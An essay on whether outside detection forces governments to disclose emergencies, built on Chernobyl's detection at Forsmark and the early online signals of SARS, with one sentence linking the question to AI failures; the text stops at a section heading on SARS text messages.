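# Outside detection and the disclosure of emergencies: Chernobyl, SARS and AI

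## Duties to report emergencies, and the claim that outsiders enforce them

Outside detection is the discovery of an emergency by someone independent of the government or company in whose territory or systems it began. In April 1986, radiation monitors in Sweden picked up fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear power plant before the Soviet government had announced the accident. In the winter of 2002–03, news and rumours of a new lung disease in southern China, later named SARS, spread abroad before the Chinese government reported it. These two cases made the idea familiar, and they suggest that such emergencies become public mainly because outsiders notice them, while legal duties to report do much less. This claim now also matters for artificial intelligence, because a serious failure of an AI system may begin inside a company's computers, where few outsiders can look.

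The "responsible party" is the government or company where the emergency began. A notification duty legally requires that party to tell named bodies or states about the emergency, either immediately or within a fixed time.

### Two notification duties

The main duty to report nuclear accidents comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies when an accident at a state's own facilities, or at those of people and firms under its control, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be one that may cross, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty sets no numerical threshold for this significance and appoints nobody to judge it, so in practice the state that had the accident decides. A government that wants to stay quiet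 can therefore argue that it judged the release too small to matter to neighbouring states.

Once the duty applies, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected, giving the nature, time and place of the accident. The treaty sets no deadline in hours. The state must then promptly provide fuller information: the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring, the protective measures taken or planned, and how the release will probably develop. The IAEA passes the first notice on to its members and the treaty's other parties. The treaty does not require the state to tell the public anything, and the state may provide the detailed information in confidence.

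The treaty's list of facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons. It covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which on its face includes a reactor aboard a submarine, as well as fuel plants, waste, transport, radioisotopes and power sources in space. A warhead accident falls under a separate article, by which states "may notify", so reporting it is optional. Some governments promised more. In November 1986 the Resident Representative of the People's Republic of China to the IAEA (1986) affirmed that China would voluntarily report accidents outside the list if they might have radiological effects across a border. The note does not mention weapons, though a warhead accident that spread plutonium into a neighbouring country would fit its terms.

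The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The convention sets no penalty for failing to notify. If a year of consultation does not settle a dispute, a state can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But any party can opt out of both procedures, and the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did so when they signed. Only one article provides for outside monitoring. It allows a party that has no nuclear activities, but borders a nuclear state that has not joined, to ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible. The drafters thus saw outside detection as a substitute for notification by states that had not accepted the duty, rather than as a check on states that had.

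The corresponding duty for disease is in the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The version that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005 requires a government to assess unusual health events in its territory using a decision procedure annexed to the Regulations. The government must notify WHO within 24 hours if an event may amount to a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The 24 hours start from the assessment, so a slow assessment delays the deadline.

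States must report such risks "regardless of their origin or source", according to WHO's own overview, *International Health Regulations*, and must also answer when WHO asks about unofficial reports. WHO at first keeps a notification largely between itself and the reporting state, and shares it with other governments only under listed conditions, such as when it has confirmed international spread. Here too, there are no penalties for failing to comply. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee of member states to help with implementation, but its role is only to advise and consult.

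### Why a responsible party may prefer silence

Disclosing an emergency is expensive, and the losses come quickly. *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 law article by Malone, lists what followed once the accident was known. Diplomats left Moscow and tourists went home. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, which cost neighboring Poland a million dollars in May 1986 alone. The European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate farmers, the West German government demanded payment, the state of Oregon announced a bill of $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables, and an Italian farmer sued for $730. Hardly any of these claims had legal force. Malone thought the Soviet Union was plainly responsible under international law, but that enforcement was "virtually impossible". The losses a government could count on were in trade and reputation, and they came before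 any court ruling.

The international rules on disease long tied reporting to punishment. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969), a government that reported a first case of a listed disease had another 24 hours to report the "infected area". Other governments could then apply health measures to arrivals from that area, so a country that obeyed the rule gave its neighbours grounds to restrict its own travellers and ships. The drafters knew of this problem when they wrote the 2005 version, whose stated purpose includes avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade".

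The responsible party's choice is lopsided, then. Admission brings these costs almost for certain, while silence brings them only if somebody finds out.

A government's silence is not always calculated, however. A ministry may not know what has happened because the plant manager or hospital director has hidden it. Officials may also withhold an announcement because they only partly understand the event and fear a panic, or because the site is military. The reason for the silence affects what outsiders can achieve. Their report can inform a government that did not know about the emergency, or make it harder for one that was lying to keep denying it.

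### The claim as five premises

Put carefully, the claim that outside detection brings emergencies into the open needs all of the following to hold:

1. The emergency leaves a trace outside, meaning an effect that people can observe without the responsible party's help.
2. Someone independent reads the trace and recognises that something is wrong.
3. Someone attributes the trace, that is, shows where it came from and who is responsible.
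4. The finding reaches someone able to demand an answer, such as a government, an international agency or a newspaper that officials cannot ignore.
5. Silence then costs the responsible party more than admission.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A reactor that melts down inside an intact containment building may release almost nothing across the border. If a trace does get out, detecting it takes someone with an instrument and some idea of what a normal reading looks like. People can also recognise that something is wrong without knowing who is responsible. When a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant in April 1986, the Swedes checked their own plant first.

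The amount of proof needed to attribute harm to a state depends on who has to be convinced. The classic legal standard comes from the Trail Smelter arbitration, which Malone describes. The United States complained that fumes from a Canadian smelter were damaging forests in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause such injury when the case is "of serious consequence" and the injury is established by "clear and convincing evidence". A foreign ministry can ask an awkward question with far less evidence, and an editor may publish with even less. Weak attribution can therefore be enough to start putting pressure on a state but not enough to make it disclose an emergency, because the state can still flatly deny it.

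The people who receive the finding may also have reasons to keep quiet about it. After Chernobyl, the British agriculture minister said that the government was considering a compensation claim but hesitated because it might set a precedent for Scandinavian countries that wanted Britain to pay for acid rain. A demand for compensation differs from a demand for the facts and comes later, but the same motive could keep a government from making either. An intelligence service that detects a trace may say nothing in order to protect its methods.

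The argument depends most on the premise about costs, which is also the hardest to check because it concerns what the responsible party expects rather than what happens. Plausibly, silence protects a government from import bans and lost visitors until the emergency is discovered. After a well-attributed discovery, the government suffers those losses anyway, so silence protects it little and each further day of it reduces its credibility. But if the trace is ambiguous, or the accuser is a rival whom nobody at home believes, the government may still lose less by staying silent.

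The claim is less likely to hold than any one of its premises, because it needs all of them. If each of the five premises held in four emergencies out of five, independently of the rest, all five would hold together in only about a third. Real emergencies won't match this calculation exactly, and the premises probably reinforce one another, because a big release is easier both to notice and to trace. Still, the calculation is a reason to distrust an argument that begins with a famous success and takes every premise for granted.

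None of the five premises involves a law. If they hold, the emergency comes out whether or not anyone had a duty to report it. Saying that outsiders *enforce* a duty adds the claims that there was an obligation and that detection made the responsible party meet it.

### Four meanings of enforcement

People can easily talk past each other about whether detection "enforces" a duty to report, because they may have different results in mind. The weakest is exposure, where the public or other governments learn of the emergency from any source. Admission is stronger, because the responsible party itself has to confirm that the emergency happened. Full disclosure is stronger still, because that party has to give the facts others need to protect themselves.

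The nuclear treaty follows roughly the same steps. A state must first notify the IAEA and the affected states "forthwith", which is an admission. It must then provide causes, quantities, weather data and forecasts, which is full disclosure or close to it. A foreign laboratory can measure some of this itself, such as which radioactive substances are in the air. But it can only estimate how much material has escaped from a distant building, and it has little means of knowing how much more is about to escape. So even if outsiders expose an accident quickly, the state's duty to disclose the rest remains unmet.

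Deterrence means that a government or company reports an emergency promptly, or does not try to hide it, because it expects outsiders to find out. When deterrence works, the only visible result is an official report that arrived on time, and that report looks the same whatever the official's reason for sending it.

Outsiders can expose an emergency without getting the government responsible to disclose anything, as an invented case shows. A chemical works spills solvent into a river a few kilometres above a border. Anglers in the downstream country find dead fish, a university laboratory identifies the solvent, and a newspaper points out that only one factory on the river uses it. The downstream waterworks closes its intakes. The upstream government never comments, so the waterworks doesn't learn how much solvent went into the river or whether the leak has stopped, and it reopens the intakes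 on a guess. The next year the factory has another spill. Having been caught the first time, it hides this one by holding the waste back until a night of heavy rain, when the river will dilute it and nobody is taking samples.

### The founding cases came before the duties

Chernobyl and SARS are the usual evidence that outsiders enforce duties to report. In both, the duty in question did not yet exist.

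The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted the early notification convention on 26 September of that year, and it came into force on 27 October. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes how few arrangements existed before then. Work in the 1960s on an emergency assistance treaty had failed. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the Dutch, Swedish and American governments asked the IAEA to start work on a convention, but the prevailing view was that a binding text would take too long and that advisory guidelines should come first. The agency issued non-binding guidelines on reportable events in 1985. Some countries had bilateral agreements, and Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had a 1963 mutual assistance agreement, to which the Soviet Union was not a party. After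 Chernobyl, states negotiated binding conventions on notification and assistance in four months.

The Soviet Union may still have had some obligation. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable after two British warships struck mines in its waters. The court reasoned that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, and that "certain general and well-recognized principles" required Albania to warn approaching ships even without a treaty. Malone uses the judgment to argue for Soviet responsibility, and a lawyer could argue from it that states have a duty to warn neighbours about a radioactive cloud. But such a duty did not specify which agency should receive the warning or what facts to report, and the 1986 convention added both.

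The International Health Regulations in force when SARS appeared did not require states to report it. The 1969 Regulations already required health administrations to notify WHO "by telegram or telex" within 24 hours of learning of a first case, but only for cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. WHO's *Amendment of the International Health Regulations (1969)* (1981) removed smallpox from the list, and the change took effect for China, among other states, in January 1982. The list still contained only the other three diseases when SARS, a new pneumonia, appeared.

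The old rules were fairly strict for the listed diseases. Governments had to send weekly reports from towns next to ports and airports, and WHO had to tell all health administrations when reports were missing. WHO could investigate a dangerous outbreak on site only if the disease was listed and the government concerned consented. A country could stay silent about an unlisted disease without breaking these rules. The 2005 revision, largely a response to SARS, replaced the list with a duty to report any event that might become an international emergency.

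No specific duty to report existed in 1986 or 2003, so the disclosures of Chernobyl and SARS cannot be credited to one. This supports the claim that detection works without law, but weakens the claim that detection enforces the law. The two cases also cannot show whether detection works better than law, because there was no specific duty to test. More likely, detection helped to create the duties, which governments wrote after each embarrassment. Evidence of enforcement in the strict sense has to come from nuclear accidents after October 1986 and outbreaks under the 2005 Regulations, when governments had a specific duty to report.

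## Forsmark and the Soviet announcement of Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded five months before the Early Notification Convention, so the days that followed show what outside detection could do without legal support. Times are in Swedish summer time, with local times added where they differ. Finland was one hour ahead of Sweden, and Moscow and Ukraine were two hours ahead (GMT+4).

### The weekend before the alarm

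The reactor in Ukraine exploded at 01.24 local time on Saturday 26 April, which was 23.24 on Friday in Sweden. *Kärnkraftsolyckan i Tjernobyl den 26 april 1986* (Brandsjö, Reizenstein and Walinder, 1992) describes two explosions that blew the roof off the reactor building and sent radioactive material high into the air. The reactor lacked the heavy concrete containment that surrounds Western ones, and its graphite caught fire, so the accident was almost certain to leave traces abroad.

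The Soviet leaders did not grasp at first how bad the accident was. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), from the National Security Archive, includes the energy ministry's first report to the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party. According to that report, the fire was out by 3.30 a.m., the core was being cooled, and the health ministry saw no need to evacuate Pripyat, the plant's town of about 48,000 people. In fact the core was exposed and burning. A government commission left for Chernobyl the same day. The Politburo member Vitaly Vorotnikov then noted in his diary that the accident was much more severe than Moscow had thought, and that the leaders had decided to evacuate Pripyat. Buses took the residents away on 27 April.

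Ignorance among Soviet leaders cannot explain their silence from then on. Ivan Yemelyanov, of the institute that designed the reactor, told Western reporters in May that the commission was at work "on the very day of the accident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Set Up on Day of Blast, Soviet Declares*. Some people had asserted in the weeks after the accident that Moscow lacked reliable reports for two days.

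### Finnish and Swedish readings on 27 April

The cloud reached Finland on Sunday 27 April. *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988) reports that at 15.50 Finnish time an instrument at a research station went past the top of its scale, 0.02 milliroentgens an hour, and staff put this down to a fault. After 20.40 the military station at Kajaani, in the north-east, measured between 0.07 and 0.1 milliroentgens an hour and reported it to headquarters. Nearby stations did not confirm the rise, and officers took it for a random fluctuation of the kind that melting snow often causes in spring. *Ei havaittavaa haittaa…* (Rautio, 2011) says the first explanation was a natural peak in radon, a radioactive gas from the ground. Both accounts may well describe the same guess.

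Finland had a notification rule for such readings that, unlike the later nuclear treaty, set a numerical threshold. Any agency that measured more than 0.07 milliroentgens an hour, five to ten times the normal level, had to tell the other agencies that monitored radiation. The higher Kajaani readings passed that limit on Sunday evening. But according to Sipponen's chronology, headquarters contacted the Finnish Centre for Radiation and Nuclear Safety only on Monday, after a second station, at Kuhmo, had measured 0.09 milliroentgens an hour at 07.00 Finnish time.

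Swedish instruments also registered the cloud on Sunday, 27 April, when gamma radiation began to rise at some of the 25 stations where the country's radiation authority recorded it continuously. The stations were left over from the years of atmospheric weapons tests. Staff did not start collecting the data systematically until late on Monday morning, when they were already dealing with an emergency.

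So the evidence supports the accounts of unpublished Finnish readings. It gives less support to the suspicion that Finland hid them to avoid offending Moscow, at least for Sunday. Two scattered readings with plausible innocent causes could easily have been dismissed, and a civil service strike had put some measuring stations and a weather computer out of action. When officials later published a high reading from the town of Kotka immediately, it turned out to come from a faulty instrument. Sipponen reports that several later studies found no sign that the authorities had withheld information.

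Rautio is more critical, with good reason in the case of Monday. Finland's first nuclear power plant, at Loviisa, used a Soviet-designed reactor, and Finland's diplomatic habit was to avoid criticising the Soviet Union in public. The radiation centre issued its first bulletin at 16.00 Finnish time on Monday, after the Swedish news. It mentioned a reactor leak or a nuclear explosion as possible causes, and officials would not confirm that the source was Soviet.

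The first Finnish reading, on Sunday, came 28 hours before the Soviet announcement but put no pressure on anyone in Moscow, because hardly anyone knew about it. Strictly speaking, the Sunday readings were not outside detection, since nobody recognised that something was wrong. Monday better shows that detection known to only a few officials does not expose an emergency. The Finnish air force began taking air samples that morning, and soon after midday officials understood that the readings were not random, but they told the public nothing until the afternoon.

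### The alarm at Forsmark

On Monday 28 April, workers set off radiation monitors at Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm. *Chernobyl* (1986), issued that August by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, says they were on their way out and had just crossed open ground between the buildings and the gate. *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, a page by Sweden's geological survey (SGU), gives the more familiar version, in which they were arriving for the morning shift with radioactivity on their shoes. The institute handled the emergency and wrote its account within four months, so its version is preferable. The difference matters little, since in both versions the workers picked up the contamination outdoors.

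The time of the first alarm is also uncertain. The Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*, based on the memories of the meteorologist Christer Persson, puts it just before 07.00. A second Kyiv Post article, by the sociologist Rolf Lidskog, says the operations manager heard about it at 07.30. The radiation institute learned of it at around 10.00. Checks inside the plant would explain the delay.

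Forsmark's managers assumed that the leak came from their own plant. They found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings or in the air from the stacks, but they declared an alert and sent away everyone not needed to run the plant. According to Lidskog, about 800 people went to an assembly point ten kilometres away. The plant informed the local radio station. The plant's head of information, Karl-Erik Sandstedt, said on Swedish Radio that there had "probably been a radioactive release", because nothing else could explain the readings.

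The first explanation the Swedish public heard therefore wrongly blamed a Swedish plant. Announcing it early still helped, because Persson first heard of the problem from the news, and the defence scientists who soon cleared Forsmark began work because someone told them of a presumed release there. If the managers had waited until they were sure, Persson and the scientists would have started later.

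Evidence against a local leak soon accumulated. Rainwater in a boat lying on land two or three kilometres from the plant contained radioactive iodine. Concentrations were similar in several directions, whereas a leak from one chimney should mostly drift downwind. The radiation institute assembled its emergency group at 10.30 and shortly afterwards heard of abnormal levels at Studsvik, a research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast. During the afternoon Sweden's other three nuclear plants also reported increases. When the Swedes contacted them, Finnish and Danish laboratories confirmed that they had registered increases too. In Uppsala, two geophysicists carried a spectrometer onto a roof and found that the extra radiation was not natural.

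### How isotopes and winds pointed to the Soviet Union

The Swedish National Defence Research Institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers built to check whether other countries were breaking nuclear test bans. The institute heard about Forsmark at 12.15 and immediately analysed a filter that staff had just taken from the Stockholm station. The proportions of several radioactive isotopes showed that there had been a reactor accident somewhere.

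Bombs and reactors both split heavy atoms and leave much the same fragments, but a bomb makes all of its fragments in an instant. A reactor makes them over months or years, so the short-lived ones decay about as fast as they form while the long-lived ones accumulate. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, and caesium-137 one of thirty years. Fission produces roughly half as many iodine-131 atoms as caesium-137 atoms, but each iodine atom is nearly 1,400 times as likely to decay on a given day. Fresh bomb debris should therefore have almost 700 iodine decays for every caesium decay, and still several hundred after a few days. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection found about five iodine decays for every caesium decay in the fallout on Swedish ground on 30 April.

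Another form of caesium, caesium-134, is even stronger evidence that fallout came from a reactor rather than a bomb. Fission makes hardly any of it directly. It forms when ordinary caesium left over from fission stays in a working reactor long enough to absorb a neutron, and a bomb explosion is over too quickly for that. Six weeks after the accident, the ground in Sweden had 0.6 units of caesium-134 for each unit of caesium-137.

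Later measurements at Studsvik gave some idea of the state of the core. Devell, Tovedal and Bergström (1986), in *Initial observations of fallout from the reactor accident at Chernobyl*, identified sixteen isotopes, mainly ones that evaporate easily. They examined particles up to a thousandth of a millimetre across under an electron microscope and estimated from the particles' form and composition that part of the core had reached about 2,500°C.

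Isotopes could show what kind of source it was, but finding its location required weather data. To run a wind trajectory backwards, a meteorologist starts with the air at the sampling station. If the wind there blows from the south-east at 30 kilometres an hour, the air was about 30 kilometres to the south-east an hour earlier. The meteorologist then looks up the wind for that place and time, takes another step back, and continues for as long as the data are good enough. Small errors add up with each step. The method also gives a path without an end point, because the distance to the source depends on when the release began, which nobody in Sweden knew.

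The Swedish weather service sent such trajectories to the defence institute automatically every morning. The air reaching Stockholm had passed over Ukraine, Belarus, Latvia and Lithuania. This path ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The defence institute passed this on at around 13.00, 45 minutes after it heard about Forsmark.

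Persson meanwhile ran a similar calculation on a research model without telling his superiors. It pointed to a source somewhere in the south-western Soviet Union. He could not reach the radiation institute by telephone, so he faxed the result. The Kyiv Post calls him the man who raised the alarm, which gives him too much credit, since trajectories were also being calculated automatically. Later accounts also identify the source more precisely than the 1986 report does. SGU names only Ignalina or Chernobyl as the probable sources, perhaps with some hindsight.

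By early afternoon the Swedes could name a country and a type of accident. Their evidence was more than enough to justify a diplomatic question, but far short of proof that would convince a court. They continued to rule out alternatives that afternoon. Air force jets collected samples over the Baltic and at heights of up to 12 kilometres, partly to exclude the remote possibility that a satellite with a nuclear reactor had fallen back into the atmosphere.

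### Denials, then four sentences on television

A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet bodies: the state committee for atomic energy, the ministry of electric power and the committee for nuclear safety. All three said they had no explanation for the high readings, Schmemann reported in the *New York Times* (*Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*). Swedish embassy officials described this as a denial of any problem, and the denial continued until the evening. The people who answered the telephone quite possibly did not know about the accident or had no permission to speak, but their superiors knew, because they had evacuated a town the day before.

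The denials made Persson begin to fear that his calculation was wrong and that he had started a political crisis with a superpower. The Swedish energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, was less hesitant and said that whoever was responsible was breaking international agreements on warning other countries, but no treaty specifically required the Soviet Union to give such a warning.

At 21.00 in Moscow, 19.00 in Sweden, Soviet television read out a four-sentence statement from the Council of Ministers. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that work on the consequences was under way, that victims were receiving aid and that the government had set up a commission. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented, and according to Schmemann, the Soviet Union had never before officially disclosed a nuclear accident.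 The statement did not give the date of the accident or mention a fire, an evacuation or a cloud. The state news agency Tass followed it with a dispatch about accidents at American nuclear plants.

The Soviet Union admitted the accident nearly 68 hours after the explosion. This was about twelve hours after the earliest reported time of the Forsmark alarm and six hours after the defence scientists reported their conclusion.

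### How much the Soviet government disclosed, and when

At 10.30 the next morning, Moscow time, the Politburo heard that "the reactor is practically destroyed", that the cloud was spreading and that more than a hundred people were in hospital with high radiation doses, according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986). *Protocol #1* (National Security Archive, 1986) records that on the same day a special group of Politburo members and officials approved separate texts for the press, the leaders of certain capitalist countries and the leaders of certain socialist countries.

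Foreign governments had few facts. The cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986) show American diplomats in Moscow relying on Western radio, other embassies and rumour. By 11.00 GMT on 29 April they had heard nothing more from the Soviet authorities. The Swedish ambassador had sent in a long list of technical questions and received no answers. The BBC was reporting that the Soviet embassy in Stockholm had asked Swedish nuclear officials how to put out a fire at a nuclear plant. If the report was right, the Swedes learned from a request for help about a fire that the public announcement had not mentioned.

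A fuller statement on that evening's television news reported two deaths and the evacuation of the plant's settlement and three other places. It described the damage as the destruction of "part of the structural elements of the building" and radiation levels as stable. This account seriously understated what the Politburo had heard that morning about the very things people downwind needed to know.

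The Soviet government's figure of two deaths was accurate, since two people had died on the first day, but after three days of official silence few outsiders believed it. One news agency's source in Kyiv put the toll above 2,000, and an American memo in the National Security Archive collection records that "the entire intelligence community" found the figure of two preposterous. Outside detection could not settle the matter, because air filters in Sweden could not show how many people had died in Ukraine.

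Within two weeks a senior Soviet official, Valentin Falin, conceded to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the Kremlin had been slow to inform the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Falls, Reactor Cooler, Soviets Declare*. The first official statement on the causes came only in July. It blamed "a series of gross breaches" of the operating rules by workers at the plant, according to a newspaper report from the time, *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* (Papers Past). But on 3 July the head of the investigating commission had privately told the Politburo that reactors of the Chernobyl type were themselves "potentially dangerous", according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). For people living near other such reactors, that information was more useful than an account of the workers' mistakes.

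In August 1986, four months after the accident, Soviet scientists gave their detailed technical account at an IAEA review meeting in Vienna. It was by far the fullest disclosure yet, though it had gaps. Their estimate of the release relied on air samples and on fallout within the Soviet Union. Participants objected that the total would be significantly higher if it included fallout on other countries, and later assessments support them, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The release, dispersion, deposition and behaviour of radionuclides*. Foreign measurements had exposed the accident, and they also helped to correct the official account of it.

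The Forsmark alarm clearly led to the accident's exposure and very probably prompted the brief Soviet admission the same evening, but its part in the technical account given in August is much less certain. Once the accident was public, the leaders of seven industrialised countries asked the Soviet Union to explain its cause. The Soviet government also had its own reasons to do so. Notes from a Politburo session show the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, insisting on informing the West and the socialist countries, partly because some of them used reactors that the Soviet Union had supplied.

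### Whether Moscow would have spoken anyway

The accident would have been hard to keep secret even if the Swedes had not detected the radiation, because news of it could also spread by word of mouth. The authorities had moved tens of thousands of people out of Pripyat and flown more than a hundred patients to Moscow, and there were many foreign students and tourists in Kyiv. By 29 April, a German businessman in Kyiv had heard from a local employee that the authorities were sealing off and evacuating the area around Chernobyl.

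Yet the government did not announce the accident until more than a day after the evacuation. The historian Serhii Plokhy, quoted in The Washington Times (2018), writes that even local newspapers and radio in Ukraine "remained silent about the accident" after thousands had left. The Soviet state had also kept earlier accidents at its nuclear stations secret, even from the specialists who worked there, according to the historian Adam Higginbotham, quoted in The Washington Times (2019). A Radio Liberty broadcast of 29 April, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Chernobyl*, reported Western observers' view that Moscow might have said nothing had the radiation not reached Scandinavia.

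The Politburo papers do not settle whether news from Sweden shaped the decision to publish. The National Security Archive dates the full Politburo's first discussion of the accident to 28 April, the day of the Swedish inquiries, but the date alone does not establish a connection. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) repeats a story that Gorbachev wanted prompt publication and met resistance from colleagues. The agency added that his supporters might have spread the story to clear him. If the story is true, a faction already favoured openness, and the foreign inquiries strengthened its argument.

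The answer also depends on what one imagines going differently. Suppose only that the monitors at Forsmark had not gone off. Staff at the Stockholm sampling station had already taken that day's filter, the Finnish air force was collecting samples, and Studsvik had its own abnormal readings. Someone would probably have discovered the fallout within a day or two, and the Soviet announcement would have come later by about the same amount of time.

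If the wind had carried the cloud east across Russia in those first days, and away from Scandinavia, the pressure to disclose the accident would have had to come from rumours in Kyiv, the hospital patients and whatever foreign intelligence services chose to reveal. Because a whole town had been evacuated, the Soviet government would probably have issued some notice eventually, perhaps after days or weeks, though it might have been only a few lines about a fire at a power station. The government had already kept quiet for years about other nuclear accidents whose effects stayed mostly inside its borders.

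## How GPHIN and ProMED picked up SARS

Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl because the accident sent radioactive dust across borders. Instruments abroad could not detect the first SARS cases, which occurred in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. For three months, outsiders could learn about the disease only from what people in China wrote or said about it. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian news scanner, and ProMED, an e-mail list for outbreak reports, were both looking for such accounts, and both later got credit for spotting SARS early.

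### How the two systems worked

In routine disease reporting, a doctor reports a case to a local health office, which tells the province, which tells the national ministry, which may tell WHO. Any level can delay or stop a report, and the method suits only diseases that already have a name and a definition. GPHIN and ProMED bypass this hierarchy by looking for outbreaks in news, rumours and informal reports, which is called event-based surveillance. GPHIN worked by "exiting the pyramid of official reporting", according to *The Global Public Health Intelligence Network and early warning outbreak detection* (2006).

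Canada's health ministry developed GPHIN, and WHO began using it in 1997. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), written during the epidemic, describes how GPHIN worked. Software searched for key words in more than 950 news feeds and online discussion groups, and picked up over 18,000 items a day. Text-mining programs and human analysts then narrowed these to about 200 a day that deserved a closer look from WHO. If a report seemed serious, WHO could ask the government concerned whether it was true.

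At 200 items a day, WHO had some 73,000 a year to consider. It verified between 200 and 250 outbreaks a year, and GPHIN supplied the first hint of about 40% of them, or 80 to 100. Many items must have repeated the same story, but most still didn't lead to a verified outbreak, so anyone reading a single item had good reason to doubt it.

Language also limited GPHIN, which had recently become able to scan in six languages, including Chinese, but could present its results only in English and French. *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Peterson, 2008) reports that analysts translated only the titles of certain Chinese articles and e-mailed the originals to users by hand. Users who couldn't read Chinese could therefore understand little more than the titles.

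ProMED, a list run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, relies on its readers for tips. At the time of SARS it had about 40,000 subscribers in 165 countries, most of them specialists in infectious disease or public health. A tip may be a news story, an official notice or a rumour. A moderator with expertise in the field reviews it and decides whether to publish it. The moderator can publish an unconfirmed tip as a "request for information", asking whether any subscriber knows more. Hitt's *Early inklings about SARS* describes how moderators also add their own cautions. A single person with the right acquaintance can therefore get a rumour to thousands of doctors within a day, under a heading that marks it as unconfirmed.

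### The November reports of influenza

The first known SARS case occurred in the city of Foshan on 16 November 2002. On 27 November GPHIN picked up Chinese media reports of an influenza outbreak. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, by the WHO officials Heymann and Rodier (2004), reports that WHO then put its influenza network on alert. An American surveillance system had found similar reports of a severe outbreak, suspected to be influenza B, in Beijing and in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 December and again on 11 December.

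A detailed reply came on 12 December. Chinese laboratories had examined 23 samples of influenza virus, and all but one were type B, a common cause of seasonal flu. The number of cases matched the pattern of previous years. WHO found this reassuring and took it as a sign that China's influenza surveillance was working well.

GPHIN's signal reached WHO, and WHO acted on it. But WHO had asked about influenza, and the answer it received about influenza was probably true. When Chinese and foreign epidemiologists later searched for early cases, they concluded that Guangdong had probably had two outbreaks at once in late November, one of influenza and one of SARS.

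The November news stories described a severe wave of flu, and were most likely about flu rather than SARS. Peterson calls them reports of "novel infections", but only eleven days had passed since the first known case. By Peterson's chronology, the disease did not reach Heyuan and Zhongshan until the second half of December, and the early cases came in small clusters with no obvious connection. Counting 27 November as the day GPHIN detected SARS gives a lead time (the interval between an outside signal and the official report) of 76 days, but that figure is meaningless if the stories were about flu.

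Peterson also suggests that officials failed to grasp the severity until February because so little of the Chinese material reached them in English. Full translations would have helped only if the articles had described something that did not fit influenza, and there must have been very little of that to report in November. Chinese health workers became alert to a "strange disease" only in mid-December, according to a political analysis in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

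By a rough calculation, the new disease added little to the usual number of pneumonia cases in Guangdong. Hong Kong, with 6.8 million people, normally had about 1,400 cases a month of pneumonia caught outside hospital. At that rate Guangdong, with about 85 million people, would have had about 17,500 a month. The 305 cases that China eventually reported for the twelve weeks to 9 February would be well under 1% of the province's pneumonia cases in that period. Doctors there became alarmed because so many health workers fell severely ill after treating these patients, according to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. A program that searches the news for key words can't find that pattern until a journalist writes about it.

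### What Chinese officials knew in January

From January onwards, ignorance is a weaker explanation for the silence. On 2 January a team of experts went to Heyuan and concluded that a virus was causing the illness. The health ministry's first team reached Guangzhou on 20 January. Experts from the ministry and the province then investigated the cases in Zhongshan, and their report went to the provincial health bureau on 27 January, marked "top secret". Nobody authorised to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but it alerted few people because most health workers were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

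Chinese regulations made any outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke sooner risked punishment for leaking secrets. The label on the report also prevented Guangdong's health officials from discussing the outbreak with other provinces or Hong Kong. Even a leaked copy would not have told doctors elsewhere that the disease was highly contagious, which they badly needed to know, because the experts had not mentioned the signs of this.

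Some news still got out. Early in January there were reports of panic buying in Guangdong's drug stores, and the government used the press to deny rumours of an epidemic. On 21 January GPHIN issued its first English-language report on "atypical pneumonia" in China. This report has a much better claim than the November stories to be GPHIN's detection of SARS, since it named the right illness. It came three weeks before the official report. Yet Heymann and Rodier mention no new question from WHO to Beijing until February. Possibly the reply of 12 December still reassured WHO, and another report of respiratory illness in southern China in winter seemed like more of the same.

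### From the text messages to the official report

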